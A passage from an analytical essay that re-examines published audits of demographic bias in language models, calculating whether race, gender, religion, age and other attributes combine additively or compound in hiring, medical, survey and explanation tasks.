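GPT-3.5 scored Black women highest and Black men lowest, whereas stacked penalties for being Black and for being a woman would have put Black women last. It scored women higher than men of the same race, and scored Black applicants lower than white applicants only among men. Adding the separate effects of race and gender would put Black women 0.080 points below white men. They scored 0.379 points above white men, so the interaction is +0.459 points, the figure in the bottom right corner.

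This is a crossover, which would appear on any scale, because being Black lowers a man's score and raises a woman's.

An and colleagues don't report an interaction term, but their figures allow a rough check on whether noise could explain the result. Averaged over gender, Black applicants scored 0.074 points lower than white applicants, a difference significant only at the 10% level, which implies a standard error of about 0.04. In a balanced design the standard error of the interaction is about twice as large, so the interaction estimate of 0.459 is at least five standard errors from zero. An auditor who looked only at race would have found the 0.074-point gap barely detectable, even with 361,000 résumés, because a penalty for Black men and a smaller bonus for Black women mostly cancelled out.

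Whether the disadvantages compound depends on which attributes count as disadvantages. If an auditor decides in advance that these are being Black and being a woman, the result is the opposite of compounding. But GPT-3.5 favoured women in this experiment, so it makes some sense to use white women as the baseline instead. From that baseline, being a man lowers the score by 0.223 points and being Black raises it by 0.156, so the two effects added together predict that Black men will score 0.067 points below white women. They scored 0.526 below. The interaction is the same size as before, but it now appears as a penalty specific to Black men.

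GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so a small average difference, such as half a point out of 100, can reflect larger changes for a few applicants. For example, an average loss of 0.3 points could mean that 6% of Black men lost five points and the rest lost nothing. An and colleagues also estimated the effect of advancing every applicant who scored at least 80, about 35% of the pool. Compared with white men, Black women's chances of advancing were 1.7 percentage points higher, white women's were 1.4 points higher and Black men's were 1.4 points lower. Adding the differences for white women and Black men predicts no difference for Black women, so the interaction is +1.7 percentage points.

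The ranking stayed the same when the prompt included a full job advert, with or without an equal-opportunity statement. The bonus for women appeared whether the job employed many women or few, and the penalty for Black men appeared whether or not the job employed many Black workers. This penalty seemed larger for applicants from the three Republican-voting states in the sample than for those from the two Democratic-voting ones, but five states are too few to say much about politics.

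The version that An and colleagues published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 covers five models, adding GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. Its abstract reports higher scores for women and a bias against Black men in "many" of the models. Their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), attributes the penalty on Black men to "most models" in one place and to all five in another. The summary gives scores for each combination of race and gender only for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it doesn't show how large the interaction was in the other four models.

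Another study found that Black men fared worst. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. The models favoured white names in 85.1% of tests and women's names in only 11.1%. Among Black names, however, they preferred women's 67% of the time and men's 15%, according to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024). The gender gap reversed among Black applicants, which suggests an interaction. These figures are shares of tests in which a group was favoured, not selection rates, so they can't be used in the interaction formula.

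### A sample large enough to test

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) show in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that such tests can use large samples. They wrote four candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real US job postings, or 24,024 profiles in total. To study race, they gave 14 models each profile under a Black name and a white name, and asked for a yes or no on a phone interview. To study gender, they gave 13 models each profile under four names: a Black man's, a Black woman's, a white man's and a white woman's. Each model therefore made 96,096 decisions in the gender test, four for every profile.

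A selection of the results, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | +1.92 (1.71 to 2.13) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | −5.80 (−6.12 to −5.48) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 (−1.18 to −0.52) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 (−2.41 to −1.82) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | +0.11 (−0.14 to 0.35) |

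GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured white names and the only one that significantly favoured men. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear racial gap. Ten of the 12 newer models in the gender test favoured women.

Gao and colleagues collected the data needed to test for an interaction between gender and race, but they published only the gender gap averaged over the two races. Claude 3 Haiku's average gap of 5.80 points could be 5.8 points for both Black and white applicants, which would mean no interaction, or 3 points for one group and 8.6 for the other. The two columns of the table don't show which is true, because each averages over the other attribute.

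The data would allow a precise test of the interaction. The intervals around the gender gaps extend 0.16 to 0.33 percentage points on either side. If the gaps among Black and white applicants vary independently, the smallest interaction detectable with 80% power would be about 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the model. The test would very likely detect an interaction as large as the 1.7 points in GPT-3.5's simulated hiring decisions. However, the intervals account for variation between job postings but not between names, so a different list of names could shift the results by more than the intervals indicate.

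Gao and colleagues also report that models which favour white names tend to favour men, and suggest that the same safety training may have shifted both preferences. This correlation between models wouldn't show how any one model treats Black women. The correlation calculated from their tables is about 0.31 across the 13 models, but it drops to −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo.

### Thirty-nine tests and two reported results

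Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, did test for interactions, but with a far smaller sample. He audited 13 model variants from eight free public platforms, including "fast" and "slow" versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Each variant rated three résumés from 1 to 100: a strong candidate for a finance job, a reasonable one for a human resources job, and an unqualified one for a senior job in fraud prevention. The names signalled six groups (Black, Hispanic and white men and women), with three first names per group. Webster submitted each version three times, which makes nine ratings per cell, although the degrees of freedom he reports for the interaction tests imply 18.

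His main analysis, which he calls intersectional, compares each of the six groups with the same résumé without a name. Across 13 variants and three résumés, this gives 234 comparisons. Gemini's fast version scored the unqualified résumé between 8 and 24 points lower when it carried any name. The largest standardised effect came from the fast version of Mistral's LeChat, which scored white men 6.3 points lower than the nameless résumé. These comparisons can't identify an interaction, because a group's score can differ from the nameless résumé's because of race, gender, the combination, or simply having a name.

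Webster used a two-way analysis of variance to test for an interaction between gender and race, meaning that the gender gap differs between the three racial groups. One test per model variant and résumé makes 39 tests. Webster writes that several models showed significant interactions and gives figures for two, Gemini's fast version (p = 0.023) and its slow version (p = 0.029), both for the human resources résumé. If no model had any interaction, 39 tests at the 0.05 threshold would still produce about two significant results on average. A correction for 39 tests would require a p-value below about 0.0013, which neither result meets. Webster labels this part of the analysis exploratory.

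The two results also point in opposite directions. These are the average differences from the nameless résumé, with the interaction calculated for Black women and white men as the reference:

| Gemini version | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | −14.9 | −5.4 | −5.3 | −6.0 | −10.2 |
| Slow | −1.6 | +1.8 | −6.4 | +2.0 | +5.0 |

The slow version produced the same order as GPT-3.5 did for An and colleagues, with Black women first and Black men last. The fast version took about 15 points off white men and about 5 or 6 off each of the other three groups in the table. Its interaction of −10.2 has the sign of compounding, but a negative interaction is evidence of compounding only when both attributes are disadvantages on their own. Here, white women and Black men both did better than white men, and Black women did not get the sum of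 those two advantages.

Webster publishes the averages for every cell, so the same calculation is possible for all 39 combinations of variant and résumé. Excluding the Hispanic names, the interaction is positive in 20, negative in 17 and zero in two, and ranges from −15.1 to +5.6 points. White men had the lowest average in 17 of the 39, Black men in 13, white women in four and Black women in two, with ties in the rest. Many of these differences are noise, but they show no sign of a general tendency to penalise Black women by more than the sum of the gender and race penalties, which should have been visible despite the noise.

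In eight of the 39 combinations, white women and Black men both scored below white men, as the stacked-penalties story assumes. In all eight, Black women did better than adding the two penalties would predict. Part of this apparently strong evidence against compounding is an artefact of choosing those eight. The choice favours combinations where white men's average is too high by chance, which makes both penalties look larger than they are and pushes the interaction upwards.

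Both zeros come from the fast version of Grok, made by xAI, which gave all six groups the same average as the nameless résumé for the finance and human resources jobs. When Webster submitted résumés for the wrong jobs, this version gave the human resources candidate and the fraud candidate 92 points each for the human resources job. A model that doesn't distinguish suitable candidates from unsuitable ones will often score demographic groups alike, so equal scores from such a model shouldn't reassure employers.

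### When averages show little

A researcher can also find no consistent disparity because changing the name alters individual answers, but in no particular direction. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 1,073 synthetic résumés, matched to real job postings. The models were GPT-4o-mini and open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The names signalled Black, white, Asian and Hispanic men and women, with 40 first names for each of the eight groups. The models produced 928,568 usable summaries, each with three factual sentences and a fourth assessing how well the person suited the job.

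Changing the applicant's name hardly affected the facts, length or general tone, but it sometimes changed the wording of the fourth sentence considerably. Llama credited the same applicant for a chief executive's job with "the ability to direct staff" when the name suggested an Asian woman, and with "staff management" when it suggested a Black man. A classifier that measures how far a text presents someone as acting on their own initiative scored the first sentence 0.08 out of 1 and the second 0.90.

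Nghiem and colleagues then asked two of the models to score candidates from 1 to 10 under all eight names. When the models read the résumés themselves, some racial groups consistently scored higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence of a summary, those consistent differences vanished or became negligible. Yet the scores for a single candidate spread further apart:

| Scoring model | Average gap between highest and lowest score, from résumé | From fourth sentence only |
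|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Gemma | 0.35 | 0.71 |

An interaction is an average, so it would miss this problem. If a Black woman's name raises the score of one application and lowers that of the next, the changes cancel out, although a real applicant might lose an interview because of the lower score. Most of this instability isn't specific to names. When changing the name produced an unusually large change in wording, rerunning the same name with a different random seed also did so in 72% to 88% of cases.

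Nghiem and colleagues didn't test for an interaction between race and gender. They tested whether the eight groups differed at all, and race alone could produce such a difference. The paper does mention an interaction with a null result, but it is between the name and whether a case is among the most unstable.

Multiple-choice tests pose a different difficulty, because good models often decline to answer. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) describes two people and asks about one of them. In one example, a Black man and a white woman each walk past someone sitting under a tree, and the question is who was trying to buy drugs. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't indicate who it was, so the right answer is "unknown". The other version states that it was the woman.

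Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked six models 5,232 questions about race and gender, half of them ambiguous. On the ambiguous half, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemma 3 and two versions of Gemini chose "unknown" 99% to 100% of the time. That is the right answer, but it leaves almost nothing to analyse. A model that chose "unknown" 99% of the time gave only about 26 other answers out of 2,616, spread across up to 30 groups formed from the benchmark's 15 racial and ethnic labels and two genders.

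Fairness metrics become erratic with so few answers. Differential fairness, which compares the groups with the highest and lowest rates, was infinite for three of the five models because at least one group had no favourable answers and another had some. It was zero, the score for perfect fairness, for the other two, even though all five models had behaved in almost the same way. Asking more questions would help only slowly, since a model that names someone in 1% of cases would have to be asked about 40,000 questions to produce 400 answers.

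Only Llama 3 often guessed, choosing "unknown" for just 24% of the ambiguous questions. On these questions, its widest ratio between two groups was about 1.7. On the questions with a clear answer, the widest ratio was nearly 11 for Llama 3 and infinite for the other five models.

Those five were also more accurate on clear questions when the right answer went against a stereotype. This finding probably rests on few questions. GPT-4o, for example, was right 91% of the time overall, 91% when the answer matched the stereotype and 98% when it didn't. The overall figure would almost certainly be higher if the benchmark had many questions whose answers went against the stereotype.

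Boufaied and colleagues did not test for an interaction, and their selection of questions would have made such a test difficult. They kept only those of the original 15,960 questions in which the two people differ in both race and gender. If a model picks the Black man over the white woman, the reason could be race, gender or the combination. They removed, among others, comparisons between two women of different races, which help to separate these explanations.

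### What holds across models and tasks

The direction of a single-axis effect can change from one experiment to another. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, while Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men. Both experiments used entry-level US jobs and signalled identity through names. One important difference is that An and colleagues asked for scores from 0 to 100, whereas Gao and colleagues' later audit asked for a yes or no. The model answered yes for 91% of candidates in that audit, so only the weakest applications could reveal a disparity. The names, the résumés and possibly the model version also differed. Neither result is a fixed property of GPT-3.5, and an interaction measured in one task may not carry over to the other.

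| Study | Models | Lowest cell | Interaction tested? | Interaction for Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Black men | No | +0.46 points |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 in gender test | Not published | No | Can't be calculated |
| Webster | 13 variants | White men in 17 of 39, Black men in 13 | Yes | −15.1 to +5.6 points |
| Nghiem and colleagues | 4 | None consistently, in summaries | No | No cell averages in main results |
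| Boufaied and colleagues | 6 | Too few ambiguous answers | No | Can't be calculated |

The evidence from résumé screening points most strongly to Black men as the disadvantaged group. They came last in An and colleagues' large experiment and did very badly in Wilson and Caliskan's, although the two experiments differ on whether women do better overall. The newer models in Gao and colleagues' audit mostly favoured Black names, but without results for each combination of race and gender, it is impossible to tell whether Black men shared that advantage.

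Of the five studies in the table, only Webster's reports a test of the race-by-gender interaction, and its two published results are about what chance would produce. The clearest interaction is in An and colleagues' figures, though they didn't test it as an interaction. Black women did better than the sum of the separate race and gender effects, contrary to the idea that penalties stack. No published cell average shows Black women losing more than the sum of the race and gender penalties.

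The newer models are therefore largely untested, although Gao and colleagues already have the data to test 12 of them. They would only need to report the gender gap separately for Black and white names.

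## What experiments find when religion, age or a third attribute is added

There is less evidence on religion, age and three-way combinations than on gender and race together. An and colleagues had about 90,000 résumés in each cell, whereas most of the studies below have between about a hundred and a few thousand answers per cell. Several also lack a cell that the interaction formula needs. Most of these studies use "compounding" or "intersectional bias" for results that could come from simply adding the separate effects, so readers often have to calculate the interaction from the published averages. The main exception is the audit by Rahul and colleagues, which tested pairs that included religion and age, but its clearest results concerned gender identity and sexual orientation.

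### Sexual orientation and religion in medical questions

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, gave nine models 2,364 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, each about an adult patient. They added one sentence to every question giving the patient's sexual orientation (heterosexual or homosexual), religion (Catholic, Muslim or atheist) or both. They intended this sentence to have no bearing on the right answer. Every version uses the same questions, so each cell has 2,364 answers.

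The word "homosexual" lowered the accuracy of all nine models, by 0.33 to 7.21 percentage points. In a follow-up with open-ended questions, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed one patient's kidney failure to cirrhosis, but attributed it to HIV when the question described the patient as homosexual.

Testoni and Calixto also report that combining orientation with religion often does more harm than the two effects added together. Their main example is Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, which lost 2.37 points for a homosexual patient, 1.10 for a Catholic one and 5.58 for a homosexual Catholic. The two separate drops add up to 3.47, so this is compounding in the strict sense. But they didn't test whether the extra 2.11 points could be noise, and the example is not typical. Across nine models and three religions, the combined drop is larger than either separate drop in 15 of 27 cases, but larger than their sum in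 only eight. For homosexual Muslim patients, it is smaller than the sum in eight of the nine models.

The baseline biases that count. Adding almost any sentence seems to lower these models' accuracy. Even adding "heterosexual" lowered it in eight of the nine models, by up to 2.65 points. Summing the two separate effects counts this drop twice, but the version with both labels has only one extra sentence. The sum therefore predicts too large a drop, which makes the combined effect look smaller than it should.

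For five of the models, the paper also gives results for heterosexual patients of each religion, which allows fairer comparisons. The table shows the interaction in percentage points for homosexual Muslim patients, using three reference patients. A negative number means compounding.

| Model | No identity mentioned | Heterosexual, no religion mentioned | Heterosexual Catholic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.61 | −0.84 | +1.16 |
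| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | +0.34 | −1.47 | +1.23 |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.29 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +2.45 | +0.38 | −0.04 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | +6.62 | +4.97 | +2.98 |

The last column gives the cleanest comparison, because all four prompts behind each number mention both an orientation and a religion. It shows no meaningful compounding. The middle column shows some compounding in three models, so the conclusion depends on which patient serves as the reference.

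Most of these numbers are probably noise. If changing the added sentence changes whether the model answers correctly on about 15% of questions, each interaction has a standard error of about 1.1 points. On that assumption, only the values for OpenBioLLM-70B are clearly different from zero in the last two columns.

Even that result depends on where the labels appear. When Testoni and Calixto moved them into the opening phrase ("A 45-year-old patient who identifies as homosexual..."), OpenBioLLM-70B's figure in the first column fell from +6.62 to −0.39.

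The claim of non-additive harm in the paper's abstract is about calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The researchers measured confidence by how consistent a model's answers were when they asked each question ten times. They then calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness. Here too, the combined harm exceeded the sum of the separate harms in only nine of the 27 combinations, measured against the version with no identity mentioned.

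### Religion, gender and disability in 2021

*Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (Magee, Ghahremanlou and colleagues, 2021), an early study of three attributes at once, tested eight much weaker models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families, which simply continued the text they received. Its 280 prompts, such as "An autistic Muslim man", combined seven options for religion, four for gender and ten for disability, including a blank or neutral option for each. Each model wrote 100 sentences per prompt, and a classifier scored their sentiment from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

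Magee and colleagues found that 19 three-label prompts (8.8%) scored lower than each of their labels alone, which is the single-attribute criterion. Only two of these, "A blind Hindu woman" and "A deaf Hindu woman", also scored lower than every pair of their labels. Neither comparison tests whether the scores were lower than adding the labels' separate effects would predict.

The published averages are enough to check at least one prompt for compounding. "A disabled Muslim man" was the lowest-scoring prompt for the GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters, with an average of 0.118. The model's averages were 0.27 for men, 0.23 for Muslims, 0.23 for disabled people and 0.32 overall. With three attributes, the additive prediction is the sum of their averages minus twice the overall average, or 0.27 + 0.23 + 0.23 − 0.64 = 0.09. The prompt therefore scored slightly better than addition predicts.

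The wording of the prompts also affected which labels counted as disadvantages. With the original prompts, men had the lowest average of any gender option, or tied for it, in every model. When the researchers put "Once upon a time" before the prompts for the smallest GPT-2 model, men had the highest average, while Muslims still ranked lowest.

### A headscarf experiment with a missing cell

Experiments on human employers can have the same gaps. For *Multiple Discrimination against Female Immigrants Wearing Headscarves* (2020), the economist Doris Weichselbaumer sent German employers about 1,500 fictitious applications with equivalent qualifications and photographs of the same woman. Employers responded positively to 18.8% of applications from "Sandra Bauer", 13.5% of those from "Meryem Öztürk", and 4.2% of those from "Meryem Öztürk" when the photograph showed her in a headscarf.

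The penalty for the Turkish name was 5.3 points, and the headscarf added another 9.3 for a woman with that name. To test whether the two penalties compound, Weichselbaumer would have needed a fourth applicant, Sandra Bauer in a headscarf. The penalties would compound only if the headscarf penalty were smaller than 9.3 points for her. Employers might have found such an application odd, although some Germans do convert to Islam. The experiment also had no male applicants, so it can't show whether gender changes either penalty.

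### Age

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic included age in an early audit, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They asked Claude 2 to make 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan. For each decision, they used all 135 combinations of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, so the design allows tests for interactions between these attributes. Claude 2 tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour people over 60. However, the main results score each attribute separately, so they don't show whether old age reduces a Black woman's chances of a favourable decision more than a white man's.

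*Neutral Is Not Unbiased* (2025) adds age to gender but never tests age alone. Ghanbari Haez and Dragoni wrote 100 short scenarios in which two people with gender-neutral names share a task, such as running a hairdressing salon. One version of each named no genders, another made the first person a woman and the second a man, and a third also made the woman younger and the man older. Five models answered questions about each scenario, including which Hollywood actors should play the two people.

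Two reviewers rated the answers to the first 20 scenarios for bias, on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the average increases over the neutral version:

| | Gender added | Gender and age added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | +0.095 | +0.135 | +0.040 |
| Reviewer 2 | +0.125 | +0.299 | +0.174 |

Ghanbari Haez and Dragoni conclude that being both female and younger compounds the disparities, but the ratings show only that answers seemed more biased with two cues than with one. If age alone had raised the second reviewer's ratings by 0.2, the separate effects of gender and age would have added up to 0.325, more than the combined effect of 0.299. The researchers ran a version with an older woman and a younger man, but the reviewers didn't rate it. The ratings are also noisy, since the two reviewers agreed on the direction of a change for only about 55% of items.

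WinoIdentity, a benchmark from 2025, builds on WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a model has to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to. It adds 25 descriptions covering ten attributes, including age, nationality and race, and crosses them with two genders to make 245,700 prompts. Across five models, confidence differed between groups by as much as 40%. The models were least confident about doubly disadvantaged people in sentences that went against a stereotype.

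This finding also shows which group comes last. Confidence fell for descriptions of privileged groups too, so part of the drop seems to come from adding any description, as with the sentences added to the medical questions. A test for compounding would have to compare descriptions with each other rather than with a prompt that has none.

### A gap of 2.55 grade levels

The largest headline figure for several attributes combined comes from a study of education. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked four models to explain maths and science problems to students with different profiles, giving no information about the students' ability. They used readability formulas to estimate how many years of US schooling a reader would need to follow each explanation. The gap between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles reached 2.55 grade levels.

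The Indian profiles combined eight attributes, including caste, income, type of college and language of schooling, and the researchers used 100 of the 5,184 possible combinations. The American profiles combined seven attributes, and the researchers used 100 of 4,860. Each sample covers about 2% of the combinations, so it can give averages for single attributes but leaves nearly all the full combinations untested.

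Gupta and colleagues say that the effects compound non-additively because the combined gaps are larger than any single attribute predicts. But adding the separate gaps together would also produce a larger combined gap. For American students, Qwen 2.5 32B's explanations were 1.79 grade levels more complex for high incomes than for low ones, and 1.72 levels more complex for the Ivy League than for other private colleges. These two gaps add up to 3.51 levels, so a combined gap of 2.55 can be explained without an interaction between income and college type.

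A second argument rests on an experiment with GPT-4o-mini, in which the researchers added attributes to the Indian profiles one at a time. The variance of the grade levels rose from 3.77 to 5.31 over the first four steps. The researchers interpret this as bias growing as identities intersect. But every attribute with any effect would raise the variance even if the effects were independent and simply added together, because their variances would add too.

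The last step of that experiment is more useful because the paper gives averages for individual cells, each based on 236 to 649 explanations. The table compares four disadvantaged combinations with their reference groups, in grade levels. Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes are India's official categories for historically disadvantaged groups, and "General" covers people outside the country's reserved categories.

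| Combination | Reference | Sum of separate gaps | Actual gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, disabled | High income, not disabled | 1.31 | 1.46 | +0.15 |
| State college, low income | Elite engineering college (IIT), high income | 1.30 | 1.15 | −0.15 |
| Scheduled Tribe, disabled | General, not disabled | 0.58 | 0.90 | +0.32 |
| Scheduled Caste, disabled | General, not disabled | 0.93 | 0.74 | −0.20 |

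Two gaps are larger than the sum and two are smaller. If the explanations are independent, the standard errors are roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so none of the differences from the sum is statistically significant. This doesn't show that the effects only add, because the smallest interaction detectable in these cells with 80% power is about 0.5 to 0.7 grade levels, about as large as the effect of disability.

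Gupta and colleagues highlight that disability lowered the explanation level most for students from Scheduled Tribes (third row), by 1.06 grade levels, and call this consistent with compounded structural disadvantage. However, students from Scheduled Tribes without a disability got slightly more complex explanations than General students did, so tribal status by itself was not a disadvantage in this experiment. Students from Scheduled Castes had the smallest drop with disability of the four groups, although one might expect them to show the same pattern as students from Scheduled Tribes.

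A simpler explanation isn't necessarily worse, and Gupta and colleagues don't claim to know which level of explanation is best for learning. They are concerned that the models inferred ability from identity. The single-axis results support that well, and income had a significant effect in all four models.

ComFair, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, can add any number of attributes to a prompt. Its paired prompts omit some of the combinations of attributes needed to test for an interaction, so a large change on the benchmark shows that the added attributes matter but doesn't establish that they compound.

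### Does a model respond to only one identity?

Some of the combined effects above are smaller than the sum of the separate effects. This may be because a model given two identity labels responds mainly to one of them. Suppose it takes 5 points off an applicant's score for one label and 8 for another. If only one label affects the score when both are present, the combined penalty is 5 or 8 points instead of 13.

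Rennard and Xypolopoulos found similar behaviour in a different task, simulating survey respondents. They gave eight models a profile, such as Black Republicans, and asked how 1,000 people who fit it would answer a survey question. They compared the results with real answers from the 15 rounds of Pew surveys described earlier, in which the effects of two identities on people's answers were almost exactly additive.

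The test uses the models' mistakes as fingerprints. For each group, the researchers subtracted the real shares of answers from the simulated ones. Here is an invented example, in percentage points, for a question with three possible answers:

| Group | Yes | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error for Black respondents | +6 | −2 | −4 |
| Error for Republicans | −3 | +7 | −4 |
| Sum of the two errors | +3 | +5 | −8 |
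| Error for Black Republicans | −2 | +6 | −4 |

If the model had used both identities, its error for Black Republicans should resemble the sum of its errors for Black people and for Republicans. It looks much more like the error for Republicans alone. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of errors point in exactly the same direction, is 0.99 with the error for Republicans and 0.76 with the sum.

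Across all pairs of identities and all questions, a single identity won in 75% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. For GPT-4o-mini it was 78.4%. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because the single identities get two chances to beat the sum and will sometimes win by luck. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore calibrated the contest:

1. They ran the same survey questions four times to measure how much a model's answers vary by chance.
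2. They built artificial errors for each pair by adding GPT-4o-mini's two single-identity errors and some of this real noise. A single identity still won 40.3% of the time, although the truth was exactly additive.
3. They built a second set from only one of the two errors, plus noise. A single identity then won 84.3% of the time, not 100%.
4. They placed the real result between these limits: (78.4 − 40.3)/(84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87, where 0 means that the model adds the identities and 1 means that it uses only one.

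All eight models scored between 0.83 and 0.95 when the limits were set using each model's own noise. The score can't distinguish a model that ignores an identity from one that gives it very little weight.

Profiles with three identities gave a similar result. The sum of all three identities' effects was the best match in 8% to 10% of cases, compared with 67% for artificial data in which the three effects add. Telling the models to consider both identities, or to reason step by step first, didn't help in the two models tested this way.

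The models were also poor at choosing which identity to keep. They kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than its importance in real answers warranted, religion 5 points less often, and gender 12.5 points more often. GPT-4o-mini mostly dropped minority identities such as Black, Hispanic, atheist and Jewish, and kept "white" too often. Llama-3.1-8B already kept race too rarely before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so that training probably didn't cause the problem.

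If models judge people in the same way, an audit could find less-than-additive penalties because one label has little effect. The medical results for OpenBioLLM-70B slightly resemble this. The model lost 7.21 points when the patient was described as homosexual and about 2 when the patient was described as belonging to any of the three religions. When the patient had both labels, it lost between 2.65 and 5.10 points, always between the two separate effects. But this pattern disappeared for Muslim patients when the labels were at the start of the question. There, the combined drop of 5.23 points was larger than either separate drop.

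The résumé scores from An and colleagues fit the idea less well. Black women's average score was higher than those of both white women and Black men, but it should have been somewhere between the two if GPT-3.5 had responded only to race or only to gender in each résumé.

Simulating a group's opinions is also a different task from judging one of its members. To simulate opinions, a model has to predict what people believe, and it can fail by relying on a crude picture of one group or by ignoring race. When a model decides whether someone deserves an interview or diagnoses a patient, identity should usually make no difference, and ignoring race is often the aim. Rennard and Xypolopoulos didn't ask their models to judge anyone, so it remains unknown whether a model that drops race from a survey profile would also drop it when screening job applicants.

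## What a finding of no compounding establishes

Few of the studies so far tested for compounding. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) did and found none. It reports enough figures to work out how much compounding that result rules out.

Veldanda tested whether language models explain a decision equally well when the person's identity changes. The test used 80 templates, 20 each for hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgment. Each template describes a person and a decision already made about them, such as a rejected loan, and asks the model only to explain the decision. Each has two versions that differ only in the person's identity. Five models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B) answered both versions of every template, which makes 400 pairs of explanations.

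The study scored every explanation on eight measures, including length, emotional tone, reading level and the number of distinct reasons given. The disparity for a pair is the absolute difference between its two scores, so it does not depend on which person got the higher score.

Seven of the templates were intersectional and produced 35 pairs. Veldanda compared the disparities in these pairs with those in the single-attribute pairs. After a correction for eight tests, every p-value was above 0.8, and on six of the eight measures the two averages were within 5% of each other. Veldanda urges caution because the single-attribute samples were much larger, at 75 to 145 pairs, but that range excludes religion, which had only 40 pairs from eight templates.

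To conclude from this that disparities don't compound, a reader has to accept four premises:

1. The test for compounding was not significant.
2. The study was large enough to detect any compounding that matters.
3. The measure would have risen if there had been compounding.
4. The comparison was like with like, so that compounding was the only thing that could have separated the two sets of pairs.

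Veldanda does not draw the full conclusion. The paper calls the intersectional analysis preliminary and says the sample was too small to detect modest compounding. But it also says the result indicates disparities of comparable size for combined groups "rather than being amplified". That interpretation requires all four premises.

The test was not significant, but a p-value above 0.8 is weaker evidence against compounding than it may seem. It is not the probability that there is no compounding. The correction also multiplies the smallest of eight p-values by up to eight, so the uncorrected value for one measure could have been as low as about 0.1.

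### How much compounding the study could have missed

The smallest effect the study could reliably detect depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With 35 intersectional pairs and 365 others, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(1/35 + 1/365), or 0.18 standard deviations. Detecting an effect with 80% power requires it to be about 2.8 times the standard error, so the minimum detectable effect is about 0.5 standard deviations.

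This assumes that all 400 pairs are independent, but the 35 pairs come from seven templates, and the five models may react to the same details in a template. If the five reacted identically, the study would be comparing only seven independent observations with 73, and the minimum detectable effect would be about 1.1 standard deviations. The true figure lies between that and the figure that assumes independence.

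Veldanda reports effect sizes calculated as the average disparity divided by its standard deviation, so it is possible to convert these limits back into words and grade levels:

| Measure | Average disparity | Detectable increase if pairs are independent | Detectable increase if only templates are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 words | 32 words | 72 words |
| Distinct reasons | 3.7 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
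| Reading level | 2.0 grades | 1.2 grades | 2.6 grades |
| Tone (−1 to +1) | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

Even on the generous assumption, the average gap in length would have had to double, from about 30 words to about 62, for the study to have a good chance of detecting it. These figures are approximate, and the study's rank-based test (Mann–Whitney) can be more sensitive when a few extreme pairs dominate the average, as they did here.

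The close match between the averages doesn't solve the problem, because the uncertainty in the estimated 5% difference is much larger than 5%. If the pairs are independent, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about 40% of the average disparity for reading level and about 75% for length.

### Disparities that arise without bias

Noise alone pushes an absolute difference above zero, as it does with the distances in the audit of 10,000 personas. A model that treats everyone the same could still write explanations for the same person that vary in length from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 21 words. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of 30 words and an average absolute value of 24 words.

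Veldanda reports that disparities within the 35 intersectional pairs were significant on all eight measures, and takes this as evidence that the pattern found for single attributes extends to combined groups. This evidence is weak because the test only checked whether the typical absolute difference was above zero, which it is almost bound to be. If 400 pairs contain no exact ties, the test gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁷ however large or small the differences are. Five of the paper's eight p-values for the full sample are about that small.

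Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that noise inflates several common measures of disparity between groups. For the variance between groups, the size of the inflation is exact:

*expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error*

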